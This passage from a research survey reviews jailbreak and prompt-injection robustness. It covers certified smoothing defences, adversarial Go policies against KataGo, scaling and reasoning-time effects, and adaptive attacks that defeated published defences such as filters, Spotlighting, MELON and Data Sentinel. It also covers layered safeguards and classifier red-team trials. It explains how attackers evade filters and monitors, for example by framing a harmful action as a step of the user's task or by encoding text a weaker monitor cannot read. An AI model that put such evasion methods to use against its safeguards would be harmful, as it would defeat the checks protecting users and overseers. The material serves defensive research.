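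*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds. Attack success fell gradually as more characters were changed, with no sudden drop to zero. The paper instead assumes that attacks fail with at least a certain probability, and fits its bounds to the measured behaviour of two known attacks. This is more realistic, but the resulting certificate is a prediction about attacks that resemble those two, and an attacker can look for a different attack that still works after characters are changed.

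Chen and colleagues avoid assumptions about the attack by certifying a smoothed filter, much as Cohen and colleagues did for images. In one version, the system hides each token with probability $\beta$ before the filter reads the prompt. If the attacker replaces $d$ tokens, all of them are hidden with probability $\beta^d$, and the filter then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. If the filter flags the original request with probability $p$, it flags the altered one with probability of at least

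$$p-(1-\beta^d)$$

Suppose the filter is perfect, so that $p = 1$, and the system blocks a prompt when this probability is at least one half. The certificate then covers up to six replaced tokens if nine out of ten tokens are hidden, but only one if half are hidden. A useful certificate therefore needs a filter that can detect a harmful request from a few scattered words.

Another version replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them. Its average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for a filter based on GPT-4o, and 6.41 tokens for one based on Llama-3-8B when the attacker could change only a set region at the end of the prompt. Both are below the roughly 20 tokens that common automated attacks add.

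*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens for Llama-3-8B while keeping 70% of the prompt visible. Its theorem requires a smaller lead in the vote than its proof does, and a simple counterexample shows that the theorem is wrong. Suppose a model refuses every request unless it sees one particular word. Every copy of the original prompt leads to a refusal, so the theorem certifies at least one changed token. But an attacker who puts that word in the prompt wins the vote, because 70% of the copies will include it. Under the condition that the proof supports, the method can't certify even one changed token at this setting. It may still be a good defence in practice, but the reported radii are not guarantees.

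Two other papers from 2026 extend the idea. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* proposes a smoothing defence that can be applied to closed models because it needs only their inputs and outputs. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* addresses whole conversations, which are harder to certify because every message gives the attacker another try.

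Most of these certificates protect a filter that reads the prompt and don't cover the chatbot's answer. Chen and colleagues also consider certifying that a model won't begin its answer with "sure", the opening many automated attacks try to force, but an attacker can aim for a different one. Certifying the answer would require a reliable way to judge whether it is harmful, and even then the provable radius would probably be small. Chen and colleagues show that no method can prove a larger radius using only how often the model's answers to noisy prompts are safe. Stronger certificates would have to use information about how the model works inside.

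## Whether more capable systems are harder to exploit

Developers would have less need of certificates if AI systems became harder to fool as they became more capable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a common assumption in AI safety that they will. Many attacks exploit mistakes that a competent person wouldn't make, so a system with a person's understanding might be no easier to fool than a person. According to the essay, capability alone probably won't be enough, and part of the evidence comes from the board game Go. The essay estimates a 20% chance that researchers will solve robustness before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that they never will.

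### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go ought to favour the defender, because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. The programs also learn by playing against themselves, so their whole training consists of trying to beat an opponent.

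They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. Go programs usually look ahead by assuming the opponent will play as they would. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could query that network on any position but didn't use its internal numbers. They began with an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as the adversary started winning.

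The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program. That took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo and exposed a much deeper weakness, which the unpatched program also had.

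| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

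People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

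### Three defences for Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. KataGo's developer had already introduced one of them in December 2022, by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But training that adversary further, using only 8% of the computing power that went into the defence, raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. Another adversary found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and loses the game as a result.

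For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Go programs generally use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make them misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the new program plays as well as the best humans when it searches deeply.

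| Defence | New adversary | Positions the defender examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Practice on ring positions | Two-stone attack | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack trained separately | 512 | 81% |
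| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, but it almost stopped winning when the program searched more. The adversary that still won 42% of games against a deep search needed 26% as much computing power as the program.

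The new ring attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Humans find all of them about equally easy to stop, but the defended programs beat the versions they had trained against and lost to new ones. The programs seem to have learned to stop particular rings instead of ring attacks in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions. They still think a fully robust Go program may be possible if researchers can generate a wide enough range of attacks. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them.

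More recent work on Go has improved the network but gives little evidence about new attacks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied. Because those games are fixed, they reveal little about how the network would do against a retrained adversary. The vision transformer, for example, lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary but 78% to a retrained one, even though it searched much more against the retrained one.

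### Larger language models

Language models are far more general than Go programs, so greater capability might do more to protect them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested two families of open models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most tests were classification tasks, such as detecting spam, in which an attacker added a few tokens to a text to change the model's answer.

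Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

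Howe and colleagues also compared what attackers and defenders gain from more computing power. Let $D$ be the amount spent on adversarial training and $A$ the amount an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relation between them was roughly a straight line with a slope $s$ below 1:

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s<1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, doubling the training compute would increase the compute needed for an attack by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more often. Attackers had this advantage at every model size tested. However, larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of training, and defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. The comparison may also understate the defender's position, because a developer trains a model once, while these attacks need a new search for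 every text. But the slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

Attackers can use better models too. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A model that resists today's automated attackers may therefore become easier to jailbreak when stronger attackers appear.

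### More time to reason

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. In most of these tests, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, even though the model had not been trained against the attacks.

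Longer reasoning made little difference when an automated attacker could reword harmful requests. The attacker usually succeeded within a few tries, often by removing obvious bad intent from the request. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of the resulting answers didn't clearly break OpenAI's rules, so the grading partly explains the attacker's success. But a vague rule is still a weakness, because a model can't reason its way to the right answer if the rule doesn't determine one.

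In the same study, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its rules, with the model set to five different levels of reasoning. The average number of attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were nearly the same, at 15.6 to 16.8, and each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. The extra reasoning was useful, but attacks still succeeded far more often than on arithmetic, where the success rate was near zero.

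Later tests of other models found a similar split. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models with reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Refusal of harmful requests barely changed, staying at around 70% for Qwen3-8B.

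Longer reasoning can also give an attacker more to read. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues counted any unsafe text in the reasoning itself as a failure, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. The harm depends on the attack. A password in visible reasoning has already leaked, but there is no harm if the model mentions a planted instruction and then ignores it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk if the model can use tools while it reasons.

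More reasoning also did little to protect a version of o1 from altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that the most reasoning Zaremba and colleagues tried lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. They suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input. To test this, they told three image-reading models to ignore text in a picture, then altered the pixels to make the models repeat it. The instruction made the attack much harder on the model with the most adversarial training, made little difference on the one with less, and made the attack easier on the one with none.

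Reasoning models aren't always the harder targets, either. *GAMBIT* (2026) reports higher attack success rates against models that reason than against models that don't.

### Capability scores barely predict resistance

In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared models' resistance to attack with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The data came from a competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan. Models with higher GPQA scores tended to be slightly more robust, and those scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness in a linear fit ($R^2$ = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31).

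Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and a better one might predict robustness somewhat more closely. The low figure also doesn't rule out an effect of capability, because the models had different safeguards. But the institute has seen much larger differences than the trend would predict. One model, for example, took roughly 40 times as long to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. Davies attributes such gains to targeted spending on extra training and on classifiers that check for harmful exchanges.

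A comparison within one model supports this explanation. The institute's testers needed far longer to get help with biological misuse, which developers had prioritized preventing, than with other harmful requests. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

### Refusing more and resisting better

Robustness can also get worse from one release to the next. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the study of automated attacks on Claude models discussed earlier, compared Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1. All three models faced the same 7,826 harmful requests under two types of attack. One is a search that revises the request step by step, and the other reframes the request persuasively once, with no feedback. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four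 of five AI judges agreed that it was.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Search, attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

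Fable 5 returned nothing in almost half of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among attempts that got a reply, the search attack worked about as well on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5 seemed more resistant to search mostly because it declined more often. Its advantage against persuasion remained even among the attempts it answered, so it handled those prompts better.

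The distinction matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score and be useless. But refusing a harmful request is still a good result, so the figures for all attempts better describe what an attacker can get. The figures for answered attempts are also hard to compare, because each model answered a different set of prompts. A model that refuses the prompts that are easiest to resist will look worse on the rest than one that refuses the hardest. Measuring how often each model refuses harmless requests would help show whether it refuses only what it should.

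The rise at Fable 5.1 is less certain than the table suggests. A newer language model wrote the attacks on it, and Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that a better attacker would succeed more often against the same target. Franco replies that a stronger attacker should have helped both attacks about equally, whereas persuasion improved far more than search. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a better writer might matter most when the attacker has only one chance to persuade. The comparison with Opus 4.8 also depends on how many of the five judges' votes are required. If two were enough, Opus 4.8 would be slightly worse than Fable 5.1, at 9.91% against 9.75%. Fable 5 does best under every voting rule.

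### Capability spent on defence

Greater capability does seem to help when developers train a model to resist attacks. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models needed fewer attacked examples than smaller ones to become equally robust, although each example took more computing power. After training against tokens added at the end of a text, larger models also kept most of their resistance when the tokens came nine-tenths of the way through, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning. Larger image classifiers also gain robustness from training against attacks.

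Even a capable model needs to be secured against many kinds of request and retested as it changes. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the failure rate on child-safety requests under the search attack fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, but the failure rate on criminal and economic requests under persuasion rose from 0.5% to 15.7%.

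## Language-model defences tested against adaptive attackers

Papers that introduce defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models often report that almost no attacks succeed. They usually test a defence with a fixed list of attacks that worked on older models, or with a general-purpose attack program that hasn't been adjusted to the defence. Many image defences looked secure in similar tests before researchers broke them.

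In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published language-model defences against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups, published the study at USENIX Security in 2026.

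### Four ways to find an attack

All the attacks in the study follow the same loop. The attacker proposes texts, scores how the model responds to each, and revises the most promising ones.

One method uses gradients, as attacks on images do, to find replacement words that would make the model more likely to comply. It is less reliable on text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel value can. The team used it against only one defence.

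Another method is reinforcement learning. In each session, a language model writes an attack, gets the target's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The program runs 32 sessions per task and uses the scores to train the attacking model to favour attacks that scored well. The attacking model also receives each paper's explanation of how its defence works.

The search method leaves the attacking model unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, rewrites earlier attempts, and a second model rates each result from 1 to 10, because a pass or fail wouldn't show progress. The program keeps a varied pool of attempts to avoid getting stuck on one idea and can query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

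The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants entered attack texts and revised them after seeing what the AI agent did.

The tests for eight of the defences used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, calendars and bookings while some of what it reads contains planted instructions. The table covers the seven that developers can add to an existing model. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo.

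| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
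| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, even with no defence, but the search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. Testing with only the fixed attack would have made that model look perfectly secure. Nasr and colleagues expect that running the search several times per scenario would raise the GPT-5 Mini figures further, though they didn't test this.

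### Better instructions

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and adds instructions for how the model should treat each. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are based on the assumption that planted instructions work by distracting the model from the user's task. The search found attacks that instead presented the harmful action as a necessary step in that task, and a reminder of the task does not stop these attacks. Competition participants also produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

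A third defence, RPO, uses an automated search to find text that is meant to stop jailbreaks when added to the prompt. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. According to Nasr and colleagues, the same kinds of attack worked on models with and without these prompting defences.

### Training on known attacks

Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks to help it resist them. MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search raised that rate to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.

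Nasr and colleagues blame the training data. All three defences trained models on attacks prepared in advance, and the models learned to resist those attacks but not new ones. Adversarial training works better on image classifiers because it keeps generating new attacks as the network changes.

MetaSecAlign's training slowed the attacker down. Successful searches took a median of 37 queries against MetaSecAlign, compared with 14 against the original Llama model. This increase hardly matters to an attacker who automates the queries.

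### Filters

The study also tested four filters, which block text that they classify as an attack. Three of them, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Google doesn't publish how the fourth, Model Armor, works. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search beat PIGuard 71% of the time and the other three filters 90–94% of the time.

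Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a filter could block them only by also blocking many real notes. The PIGuard filter already cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. That drop may explain some of PIGuard's resistance to attacks but not all of it, because the Protect AI filter reduced ordinary performance by just as much and still let 90% of attacks through.

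The search received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, an advantage many real attackers lack. But participants in the competition also beat the filters hundreds of times. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, which makes them a useful but limited part of a larger defence.

A filter's mistakes can do more harm when other protections depend on it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes an initial design that protected the model only when a classifier flagged a request as risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of all successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and protected every request.

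### Secret checks

Data Sentinel checks text with a detector model before the main model uses it. The detector receives the text along with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a secret word. If the detector fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text. The reinforcement-learning attack found texts that changed the main model's task but still let the detector repeat the word. In one test, the user wanted the model to judge the tone of a message, and the attacker wanted it to look for spam. The defence failed in every case, and the model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy.

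MELON runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize what it has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't be the cause, so MELON flags the material as containing planted instructions. The search succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model without information about MELON, because some attacks happened to take effect only in the normal run. With a full description of the defence, the attacker looked for such attacks deliberately and succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the method secret would therefore have reduced the success rate by only 19 percentage points.

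MELON seemed to make the attack much harder for human attackers. In one competition scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But these success rates depend heavily on who took part and how often they tried. In another scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an unprotected model and 23.8% against the same model with PromptGuard, although the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

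### People against programs

The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the competition's participants collectively succeeded in all 29. Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers can't yet rely on automated testing alone.

The comparison favours the humans, because they were credited with a success if any of up to several hundred people succeeded, while the search had only a single run and its results vary a lot between runs. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result shows that a large group of people finds attacks the search misses, but not that a typical person is better than the search. The human lead may have shrunk since 2025, because more capable models make better attackers.

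### Why language attacks are hard to measure

Image researchers can compare defences because they agree on limits for the attacker, such as changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. They need a limit because the right answer depends on the picture. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because developers want certain answers never to appear, whatever the user types. Any text is therefore a legitimate attack, even if it is trivial. For example, a user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it may get a harmful answer without revealing a new weakness.

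Scoring is also unreliable. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and attackers can fool the judge. If the defence includes a filter similar to the judge, the filter will block most of the answers the judge would count as harmful, so the defence will get a nearly perfect score even if it misses other harmful answers. People have trouble judging answers too, since a non-expert can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

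Automated attackers exploit flaws in how attacks are scored. In early tests against StruQ, the attacker had to make the model output a phrase that the attacker chose. It learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue repetitions. These successes revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to avoid counting such cases.

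Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaks, because a test environment can often check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file. But the attacker can still plant any text, and a realistic environment takes a lot of work to build. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain content altogether, while an image classifier has to recognize cats in some pictures and not in others. They reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

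*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026) accepts that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but argues that most of the progress has been on average cases and that the worst case has barely improved. The title goes too far if making attacks slower counts as progress, as the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaking times suggest it should.

Even without these difficulties, testing a defence by attacking it could show that it is insecure but never prove that it is secure. Nasr and colleagues say that the most evaluators can do is try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail. A low attack success rate is therefore better evidence of security when the attacker is stronger.

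### Adaptation or just more attempts

Later studies have also found large gaps between fixed and adaptive tests. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Averaged across the defences, the success rate of the most effective attack on each was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

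Part of this gap comes from the choice of test cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on 40, which the researchers had selected because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. Comparing success rates with and without a defence on the same cases avoids this problem. On the 420 cases, PIGuard, the filter that held up best in Nasr and colleagues' tests, cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. On the 40 cases, it gave no measurable protection against six adaptive attacks, whose average success rate was 32.1% without a defence and 33.8% with PIGuard.

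An attacker who adapts also gets more attempts, and the extra attempts may matter more than the adapting. Bayoumi and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using 300 harmful requests. They compared one fixed prompt per request with an attacking model that had up to ten attempts and could read each reply before trying again. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model.

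| Defence | Fixed prompt | Up to ten adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Reminder of safety rules | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The layered defence combines the reminder and Spotlighting with a final check, in which the model classifies its own answer, outside the conversation, as harmful or harmless. It was the strongest defence on both models tested, but it also refused more harmless requests. For harmless requests worded to sound harmful, the refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on the Qwen model and from 8.0% to 25.6% on a Llama model.

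The attacker's first attempt did about as well as the fixed prompt, and the gains came from later attempts. In a separate run on 100 of the requests, the attacker couldn't read the replies and learned only that each attempt had failed. It still succeeded on 70 requests without a defence and on 41 with the layered defence, close to the rates in the table. On this model, most of the attacker's advantage over the fixed prompt therefore came from trying again with new wording. A stronger attacking model might learn more from the replies than the small one in this study.

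*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, had leading language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the defender treated each message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Repetition may explain much of this increase, since an independent 1% chance of success in each round would give a 14% chance of at least one success in 15 rounds.

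The benchmark also shows that models with similar average failure rates can differ widely in a single scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had overall failure rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The models' safety rankings varied greatly between scenarios, with a Kendall's $W$ of only 0.21 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Results also depend on the choice of attacker, since three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

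### Training on a larger collection of attacks

Developers often patch a model by retraining it on the attacks that their own testers find. A better attack program should then produce a better defence, because it finds more weaknesses to train on. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this assumption by using two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect prompt injections against two small models. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the training tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

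The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Imitation training taught the model to respond to attacked material as it had responded to clean material. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The table gives the success rate of the best of three new attacks on 40 tasks. The last column shows results for a third attack program, which the team designed.

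| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's larger collection | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. With 40 tasks, each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the difference between 27.5% and 47.5% is eight tasks, and the differences in the other rows are only one or two. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they only weakly suggest that it usually gives a worse one.

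He and colleagues suggest that the existing programs find a few strategies that work and then keep rewording them. PIPETTE's attack program gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy that its earlier attacks don't explain. Its attacks produced the best defence in every row, but its collections were also the largest, so variety may not be the only reason.

PIPETTE's full defence also changes how the model trains. Before each action, the model has to check whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether the action serves the user's request. Training also scores each token $y$ that the model writes. The developer knows which text is the attack, so the program can compare how likely the model would be to write that token under two opposite orders:

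$$r(y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid\text{told to ignore the attack})}{p(y\mid\text{told to follow the attack})}$$

If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first order and 0.1 under the second, the score is about 1.8, and training makes the token more likely. A token that is more likely under the second order gets a negative score. The score helps the model learn which part of its response went wrong, while a single pass or fail for the whole task would not.

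The defended models resisted two automated searches well. With this training, the stronger search's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10% of tasks on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, and from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from Alibaba. Across three models and both searches, success rates against the defended versions ranged from 0% to 10%. The defended models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

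These searches learned from the defended model's behaviour, but the researchers didn't tailor them to PIPETTE. The searches had about 250 attempts per task and used an attacking model with only 4 billion parameters. Even against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, the stronger of them succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks. Nasr and colleagues' search, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in every scenario against an undefended Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The smaller Llama may have been harder to exploit partly because it often fails to complete tasks, including the attacker's. But MetaSecAlign also looked fairly secure in the PIPETTE tests, where attacks on its 8-billion-parameter version succeeded 12.5% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' search, which is stronger than any attack yet tested on PIPETTE, succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign's 70-billion-parameter version.

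## Tests that measure the cost of breaking deployed safeguards

Companies release chatbots knowing that a determined attacker can probably get past their defences, so they need to know how much work an attack takes. In classical computer security, this is known as the work factor. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of language models should measure it too. They imagine one model that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that complies only on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts would give both models an attack success rate of 100%.

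### Layers of protection

The best-protected chatbots combine refusal training with filters and monitors. The filters check the user's message before the model reads it and the answer before the user sees it. The monitors examine the model's reasoning or internal activity, which may reveal a harmful answer even when the visible text is encoded or translated.

If refusal training stops 95% of attacks and a filter catches 95% of the rest, only one attack in 400 succeeds. The real success rate is usually higher, because a disguise that gets past the refusal training may also get past the filter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the example of an attacker who communicates with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. But layers also limit the attacker, because a request garbled enough to pass the filter may be too garbled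 for the model to answer well.

Companies can also act against accounts, which makes it harder to try thousands of variations of an attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), accounts that exceed a risk threshold get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply to a programme for vetted users, or suspend the account. OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is imprecise and will catch some legitimate security researchers.

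Stricter safeguards can make a model less useful. In tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also allowed fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

### Trials of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on conversations that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first trial, which Anthropic reported in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which in this trial meant a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing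 power for everyday use.

A lighter version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic opened this version to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got past all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The total hours are not a reliable estimate of the effort needed to break the system, because many participants probably tried the same ideas and a few experts may have done most of the useful work.

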